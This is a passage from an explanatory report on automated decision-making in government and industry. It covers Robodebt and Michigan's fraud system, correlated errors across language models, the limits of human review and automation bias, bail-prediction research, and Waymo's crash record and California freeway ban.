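Both systems mostly did what officials had designed them to do, so better code would not have fixed the problems. In Australia, averaging would have produced the same false debts on paper, only more slowly. Officials there adopted a rule that conflicted with legal advice, and removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. They made recipients disprove debts that the department had not proved, and paid debt collectors by commission. In Michigan, the agency chose to treat a failure to respond as fraud and to let accusations take effect without anyone reading the file.

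Robodebt had some software faults too. A whistle-blower at Centrelink, the government's welfare office, reported that the system sometimes counted income twice because it misidentified an employer. The whistle-blower also said that managers did not let staff check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The royal commission recommended investigations of individuals, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that these are now complete.

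Automation removed a limit on how far a bad rule could spread. Before Robodebt, the department reviewed roughly 20,000 discrepancies for each financial year. Officers seldom averaged income, and usually only when the recipient agreed that the average reflected their real income. The department could not have pursued hundreds of thousands of people if it had still needed an officer for every file.

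These cases show how an institution can keep repeating a known error, but they are weak evidence about modern AI because both systems followed written rules. The cases also cannot show how often automated systems fail, because governments hold inquiries into disasters but seldom into systems that work.

### When different organisations make the same mistake

An office can look for patterns in its own decisions, but when many organisations use one system, or different systems that make similar mistakes, each sees only a small part of the harm. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop.

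In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model of hiring to show that firms can be worse off overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise have used. If two firms hire one after the other from a shared ranking, the second takes the next name on a list that contains the same mistakes. A second firm that makes its own assessment may instead find a strong candidate whom the first ranking placed too low. The benefit of that separate assessment can outweigh the shared algorithm's extra accuracy.

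A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can normally try another, but if every employer uses the same system, the same person may be rejected everywhere. *Picking on the same person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines this risk and proposes that systems with shared components, such as the same underlying model, tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies really differ in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Error consistency, by contrast, does not depend on which wrong answer each model gives.

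When two models on the smaller leaderboard both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

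The comparison with chance overstates the problem somewhat. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who both got a question wrong would also agree more often than random guessers. The study did not measure how much more often, and the models it tested are now far behind the leading ones. Still, the link between accuracy and shared errors suggests that buying the best model from each of two suppliers does not guarantee independent answers.

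The researchers then simulated hiring by having twenty models score real CVs against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the twenty, around 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Some of the applicants who received no interview may have been unsuited to any job of that kind, so excluding them would not have been a mistake.

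A shared model also benefits some applicants. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so the number of people hired barely depended on which models the firms used. With a single shared model, successful applicants received more offers and ended up in jobs they preferred. The number of applications a person could send also mattered less, which helps people who lack the time to apply widely. Sending thirty applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

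Among the AI arrangements, employers did worst at hiring the applicants people had rated highest when they all shared a single model. They did best when each firm used a recent model from one of several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Accuracy can therefore matter more than diversity, and a rule that forced firms to use different but less accurate models could lead them to hire weaker applicants.

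### Why a second model is a weaker check than it looks

An organisation that distrusts one model may ask another to check its work. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 10% × 10% of the time, or 1%. If the misses are correlated, the figure is higher:

share of errors that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors that each checker misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical misses. The first term is the share that independent checkers would both miss, and the second is the share that correlation adds. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5% of errors.

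| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 1,000 errors | Caught by the second checker after the first missed them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of errors that get through. At 0.5, 5.5% of errors get through, the same as with an independent second checker that misses 55% of errors (10% × 55%). An organisation choosing a second checker should therefore be willing to give up a good deal of accuracy for independence. A supplier who multiplies two miss rates to advertise a combined figure is assuming that the correlation is zero, and should have to show that it is.

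When two checkers are equally accurate, ρ equals the kappa used to measure error consistency. People's errors overlap too, so a second human opinion can also be less independent than it seems.

Models used to grade other models have a related weakness. Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others' answers by comparing them with its own. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked any wrong answer they shared with it as correct. The overstatement was often especially large for models from the grader's own company. Anyone who uses one model to estimate another's error rate needs a set of answers that people have checked independently.

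A second model is still useful when it disagrees with the first. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combined several equally accurate models and sent a case to a human expert when the models disagreed or when small changes to the input altered their answers. This let far fewer errors through unreviewed than checking a single model in the same way, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. On some datasets, almost no errors got through. But the researchers assumed that the expert would always be right, and they warn that models can agree and still all be wrong.

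### Safeguards against repetition

One safeguard is to release a system in stages, starting with a small number of cases and comparing its decisions with careful manual ones before expanding. The size of the trial limits which errors it can find. A random sample of 100 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one person from a subgroup that makes up 3% of claimants. For the same chance with a subgroup of one in a thousand, the office would need about 3,000 cases.

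Robodebt shows that finding the fault may not be enough. Its pilot revealed the problem, but managers, who judged success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, went ahead anyway. A trial would protect people better if the organisation decided beforehand what result would stop the release, and gave someone outside the project the power to stop it.

Monitoring after release can catch faults that were too rare to appear in the trial, or that arise when the system's users or the law change. The reasons decisions are overturned are particularly informative. In Michigan, a monthly count of those reasons could have pointed to wage averaging long before the full review did. But when 93% of cases are never appealed, an office also needs to recheck a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

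The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the welfare agency bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also called for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and for agencies to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

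Incident reporting combines what separate organisations see. If fifty employers use the same hiring tool and each receives two complaints from older applicants, no single employer can see much of a pattern, but it would show up in a shared register of all 100 complaints. The definition of an incident must therefore include small harms that recur. A wrong debt of a few hundred dollars would seem too minor to report on its own, even if it were one of 100,000 that together amount to a national scandal.

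Somebody must also act on the reports. Staff, welfare charities and journalists all warned the Australian government about Robodebt. Some people accused of owing money died by suicide, and the royal commission found that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of individual cases but not to a substantive review of the scheme. The Ombudsman could investigate but relied on the departments for information, so the commission proposed legally requiring department heads to assist him.

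Once someone has confirmed a fault, the system's owner can recall the system by switching it off or correcting it everywhere. One repair corrects every copy that receives it, whereas a department has to retrain its caseworkers one by one.

This advantage has limits. Developers need to know who is running which version, and cannot force a repair on customers who keep their own copies. A faulty repair also spreads everywhere, so it should be released in stages. An organisation can switch a system off quickly only if it has another way of doing the work. When Robodebt's online process failed, the Australian department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

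Repairing the system protects only future claimants, so the organisation must also reopen every past case that the fault could have affected, including those where nobody complained. Michigan did this case by case and finished two years after it had stopped the automatic decisions. It reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. Australia took a quicker route in 2020, when it reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. This meant people did not have to prove they owed nothing, although it presumably also cancelled some genuine debts. A blanket remedy makes sense when the rule is invalid, while individual review makes more sense when the rule was right for many of the people it affected.

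Either approach depends on records of which rule or version produced each decision. Even with these records, some people are hard to reach. The Michigan Governor's Office's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reported that nearly 40,000 residents had received refunds totalling more than $20.8 million, but that about 500 had yet to claim theirs, more than three years after the automatic decisions ended. A refund also cannot undo the effects of a criminal charge. Michigan had brought charges that it later dropped, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

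Using several different systems limits how far any one fault can spread, but it gives auditors more systems to examine and developers more to repair. It also helps less than one might expect from the number of suppliers. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, replacing one shared model with a mix removed most of the exclusion, but even with twenty different models, a fifth of applicants got no interview.

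The data a second system uses may matter more than who built it. Any program that checked Robodebt's debts against the same annual tax figures would have tended to confirm them, however different its design. A check against fortnightly payslips would have exposed the fault.

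## Can a human reviewer catch a machine's mistakes?

A caseworker with a claimant's payslips could have seen that a Robodebt calculation was wrong. Many rules for algorithmic systems rely on such a person to watch the system, make the final decision or hear the complaint. In the United States, keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

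Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. An organisation can therefore fall outside the article by having a person make the final decision, provided that person does more than approve the system's output.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must also help overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary skills. These duties do not yet apply in fields such as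 employment and credit. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Colorado's new statute gives people a right to meaningful human review after an adverse outcome, but no right to opt out of the automated process, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). California lets people opt out unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer. The privacy group EPIC notes that Colorado's right applies only in some cases, that many industries are exempt, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

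All these provisions work only if a person who looks at a system's output can tell when it is wrong. Otherwise, review adds a delay and a formal sign-off but no protection. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by naming automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will just print a warning to meet their duty to raise awareness of it. They also point out that this duty falls on the developer, even though the deployer controls the workload and working environment that help cause the bias.

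### Green's argument against relying on oversight

The best-known critique is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, in which the public policy scholar Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

One of the two flaws Green found is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. The research he reviewed suggests that people are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, so they often follow it when it is wrong and override it when it is right.

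An oversight policy can also be worse than none, because it lets an agency avoid defending an algorithm on its merits. Suppose an agency wants to use a risk score that critics consider unreliable. The agency replies that the score is only advice and that an official always decides. This weakens the objection, although nobody has improved the score and the official may be unable to spot its errors. If something then goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

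Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The second flaw depends on the first, because if reviewers do catch most errors, the reassurance a policy offers is deserved. So the argument depends on how people behave when a machine gives them bad advice, which researchers have tested many times.

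### What people do with wrong advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary.

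On average, people and machines together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the machine (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the collection, people using a machine's advice did worse than the machine alone on one task and better on another. The machine was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine's advice. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

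This complicates oversight policies, since an office often buys a system because it outperforms the staff. But the pooled figures measure average performance, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy slightly might still prevent the few most harmful errors. The experiments also predate the current generation of models.

Studies that plant errors test a reviewer more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the share for very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

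Teaching people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six diagnoses.

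The doctors who received the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. However, every doctor in the trial had AI advice of some kind, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

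Some apparent deference to a machine is coincidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* counted how often doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as an AI assistant. Doctors who could see the wrong suggestion matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. Doctors who could not see it, because the assistant was running only in the background, matched it in 19 of 47, or 40%. The difference was not statistically significant. Greater vigilance towards the machine will not prevent mistakes that a reviewer would have made unaided.

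Reviewers may also recognise a problem and let it through. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which European Commission researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some participants had advice from a system that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, while others had advice from a system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned the first group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed both systems equally often.

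Participants' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose performed, and the discriminatory system was more accurate in the researchers' checks (over 91%, against under 85%). Some participants may therefore have followed it because they expected to earn more. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A law that tells employers to appoint a reviewer does little about discrimination if the reviewer believes the employer prefers the machine's choice.

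### Are odd errors easier to catch than plausible ones?

The most encouraging result comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated intensive care ward in London, 38 doctors prescribed two drugs for patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin. Each doctor chose doses before seeing the machine's recommendation, then said whether they would stop it from being carried out automatically. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. When a researcher playing the nurse tried to change the doctors' minds, the doctors changed the dose only 5% of the time.

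The intensive care doctors did much better than the radiologists reading mammograms, which suggests that glaring errors are easier to catch. But the two experiments differed in other ways. The intensive care doctors had made their own decisions first, were under no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate.

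Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors. These doctors looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but did not look back more often at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew. That method would fail on a dose that was normal for most patients but wrong for this one.

If reviewers mainly catch errors that look strange, the errors that remain after review will mostly be plausible. A false Robodebt demand for A$3,000 looked much like a correct one. Fabricated legal citations have the form of real ones, and hundreds of lawyers have filed them. As described earlier, stronger models' wrong answers to grid puzzles came to resemble people's. If the same shift holds for other work, it would also make review less effective, because fewer errors would look strange enough to prompt a second look.

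The intensive care doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a hospital's system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, doctors would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and 2,871 of the safe ones, so only about one stop in 36 would prevent an unsafe dose. Some of the other stops would be reasonable differences of opinion, since nobody knows the ideal doses. Even so, a manager who saw these figures might press the doctors to trust the system more, and the doctors would then catch fewer unsafe doses.

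### Pressure to agree, and who takes the blame

Outside the laboratory, reviewers work through queues of cases and answer to supervisors. Green told the Financial Times that tight schedules and heavy caseloads are one reason oversight fails. The Ford School (2025), his department at the University of Michigan, republished the comment.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, looked at a tool called Avola, which caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. The city's public register of algorithms stresses that caseworkers have the final say. A legal adviser from a civil society group observed that the register could not convey the conditions in which they exercise it. They might be short of time, and anyone who departed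 from Avola's recommendation might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check.

The researchers did not interview any caseworkers, so these pressures are possibilities an outsider raised. But if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a half-hour report, a caseworker with twenty files to finish has an incentive to disagree only when very sure. Caseworkers may also assume that a program that "implements the law" cannot be wrong, even when its records are out of date.

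The city did not track Avola's errors, so nobody there could say how often caseworkers ought to disagree with it. The city's internal assessment described the errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Claimants' complaints went to the caseworker already responsible for the case.

When Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its fraud findings, it reversed those that had involved an investigator about half as often as those the computer had made alone. The investigators may have prevented some errors, although the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways. But wage averaging accounted for most of the reversals in the investigators' cases, and an investigator who applies the computer's faulty rule will repeat its error.

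People in these jobs can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". They take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Green cites this work in his account of how oversight policies shift responsibility. In one of his cases, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false face-recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives should have looked for better evidence, but blaming them also drew attention away from the decision to give them the software.

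The AI Act's awareness duty could have a similar effect. Once a developer has warned reviewers about automation bias, a missed error is easier to blame on the reviewer personally, however heavy the caseload.

Blaming a reviewer is fairer when the reviewer had the means to check. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* cites guidance from the American Bar Association that lawyers must verify everything an AI tool produces. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, so one who files an invented case has skipped an available check. A caseworker who sees a program's final answer but has no access to the records behind it is much less able to catch a mistake.

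### Conditions under which review helps

The doctors in the simulated ward had time, relevant expertise, the power to stop the machine, and a plan of their own to compare with its recommendation. The plan may be the easiest of these to reproduce elsewhere. Green discusses "cognitive forcing", which means designing a process so that people must think for themselves before accepting advice, for example by recording their own answer first. This takes up much of the time the machine was meant to save, so an office might reserve it for the most serious decisions.

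Separate judgements can be very valuable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Combining the answers of doctors and AI models gave more accurate results than either group alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. This is consistent with the less encouraging experiments, since a doctor who reads the machine's answer first may adopt its errors, so that fewer cancel out.

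Reviewers also need information that the machine did not supply, and a quick way to use it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. A benefits program that links each income figure to the payslip it came from is easier to check than one that gives only a total. Explanations of the machine's reasoning are less dependable. The same review reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference on average.

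A warning attached to a particular case may do more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI were given six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light-style rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot show which cue helped. Like any check by a second model, the ratings can also miss errors that all the models share, and a reassuring colour would then make a doctor less likely to catch them.

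Expertise in the work itself seems to protect reviewers from automation bias, as it did to some extent with the mammograms. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast cancer assessments, doctors further on in their radiology training were much less prone to it. The Berlin research institute HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable in lending when a case is ambiguous. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that people add most where they are better than the machine. An office could therefore send its reviewers the kinds of cases they are known to judge well, rather than asking them to glance at everything.

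None of this helps a reviewer who has no authority to overrule the system, or who is penalized for overruling it. If quality assurance staff check only the cases where a caseworker disagreed with the program, agreeing will always be safer for the caseworker. Checking a random sample of agreements just as strictly would remove that bias. Reviewers who keep finding the same fault also need a way to report it to someone who can change the rule.

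An office can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as the medical trials did. Suppose it adds 100 known errors to the reviewers' queue over several months, and they catch 70. If they also catch 14 real errors in that time, the office can estimate that there were about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7) and that about six got through. The 70% catch rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the office should copy them from mistakes that past appeals exposed. It must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors affect a real person.

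Planted errors would supply the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. They would also ease a problem that Laux and Ruschemeier raise about enforcing the AI Act: nobody can prove automation bias from a single decision, and for many decisions the right answer is hard to establish. With a planted error, the office knows the right answer in advance. If reviewers catch only a fifth of the planted errors, the office cannot count their approval as a safeguard until it has changed their working conditions and tested them again.

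## Should a machine be judged by how well people do the same task?

An office that plants errors in its reviewers' queue can learn how many mistakes get through, but it still has to decide how many it will accept. A common way to decide is to compare the machine with the human baseline, meaning the error rate and error pattern of the people who do the task now. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 3% of 10,000 claims a year and a program would wrongly refuse 2%. An office that rejects the program because it is imperfect will wrongly refuse 100 more claims each year than if it had used the program. In medicine or driving, the same choice can lead to deaths.

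Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on algorithms, both in officials' heads and in the procedures groups use to make decisions. These human algorithms suffer from fatigue, poor memory, racial prejudice and groupthink, and they are far from transparent. Coglianese and Lai therefore want officials to ask, case by case, whether a human or a digital algorithm would work better, and to adopt a digital system only if it would bring a demonstrable improvement.

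The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that people are inconsistent as well as biased. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) summarises his account of this "noise", in which a decision can depend on the weather or on whether the judge has had lunch. A defendant has reason to object to such a decision even if the judge's errors balance out over a year. A conventional scoring program gives the same file the same score every time. Language models are less consistent than that, since rewording a question can change their answers.

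The human baseline should be the service people actually get. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that some public defenders in Louisiana have had caseloads as high as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each. A tool that performs worse than a good lawyer with enough time might still improve on that service.

### The bail study

The most influential evidence for the human baseline comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied more than half a million cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law allowed judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from the current charge and the defendant's record, then tested it on cases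 not used in training.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. In the main analysis, "crime" meant missing a court date, though the researchers also looked at new arrests.

Some of the outcomes these estimates need were never observed. If a judge jailed someone whom the program would have released, nobody knows whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers can estimate this from the records of similar defendants who were released, but the judge may have jailed this defendant for a reason missing from the file, such as threatening behaviour in the courtroom.

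Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the program choose ten more to jail. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the program chose better than the strict judge. This comparison requires no guessed outcomes, but it can only test jailing more people than lenient judges do. The study's main estimates also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend partly on guessed outcomes.

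In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein reports that the comparison showed strict judges did not limit their extra strictness to the riskiest defendants. If they had, they could have jailed as many people and achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in crime. He attributes much of the judges' error to "Current Offense Bias", or giving too much weight to the present charge. This bias leads judges to jail low-risk people accused of serious crimes and release high-risk people accused of minor ones.

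The study is strong evidence that judges ranked this risk badly, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted the program, because judges might override it in the wrong cases and some may have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, also warns that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination when discrimination has shaped the outcome it predicts. New arrests, for example, partly reflect where the police patrol.

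### What a lower average can hide

A fall in total errors can hide a transfer of harm from one group to another. The benefits program described earlier made fewer errors than the caseworkers, but it raised the risk of a wrong decision from 5% to 100% for one subgroup of claimants, while everyone else's risk fell to zero.

An average also doesn't show which errors the developer could easily have prevented. A program can do better than people overall and still make a mistake that any competent person would avoid, such as citing a case that does not exist. Once the program is ahead, comparing its total errors with the human total gives the developer no reason to fix that mistake.

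People may also find a machine's decision harder to contest. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State*, base the legitimacy of government agencies on public faith in their expertise. If they are right, a low error rate does not make up for an agency's inability to explain its program's decisions. *Competing Algorithms for Law* opposes full transparency, because people who can see exactly why an algorithm rejected them can manipulate it. It proposes instead that the state, a university or an employer lock away some untested data on which rival algorithms can compete. A rejected applicant could then show that a better algorithm exists, but this would not show that the decision in their own case was wrong, which is usually what they want to contest.

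Even if an AI system reduces total harm, someone hurt by an error that no human would make may have a complaint about its adoption if it raised their own risk. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian after such cars had cut every pedestrian's risk by 90%. Before the accident she had good reason to want them on the road, just as a patient has good reason to take a vaccine with a rare side effect, so her injury does not show that allowing the cars was wrong. The benefits claimants do have a complaint, because adopting the program raised their own risk twentyfold, and a gain to other people does not answer that complaint.

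The pedestrian may still have a complaint about the particular fault. If the developer knew that its cars ignored traffic cones and could have corrected this, she was entitled to the lower risk that the correction would have given her. Whether she should receive compensation is a question for liability law. The strangeness of an error matters mainly because somebody could often have prevented an error that every competent person avoids, and because other people may have relied on it not happening, as road workers do when they stand behind cones. Apart from that, being hit by a car because of a strange software error is no worse than being hit by a drunk driver.

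### Waymo's safety record and the California freeway ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its supporters most often quote the company's calculation that these cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, regardless of who was at fault.

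Waymo took the human rate from police reports and state mileage data, and adjusted it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the rate because about 32% of injury crashes in the United States go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The result does not depend heavily on the correction, since crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and Waymo did not correct the rate for those. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

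These figures show little sign that harm shifted to new victims. Crashes injuring pedestrians fell by 93%, those injuring cyclists by 86% and those injuring motorcyclists by 82%. But the mix of crashes changed. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and made up about half of the remaining injury crashes. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, found that Waymo's cars were often the ones struck. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

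IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in what counts as reportable.

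The IIHS analysis was independent, but the data came from the companies. Researchers read each crash description and judged whether an ordinary person would have called the police. Waymo's competitors, unlike Waymo, do not volunteer their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

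On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that another appeared to try to get past a police patrol holding back traffic. The department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

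Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

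The good safety record and the ban are compatible, partly because they concern different roads. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for reliable statistics. The company also does not claim that the 82% figure shows its cars are "safe enough", a judgement it makes separately before releasing new software. It does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles to detect a difference from human drivers. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so at that rate human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's whole distance.

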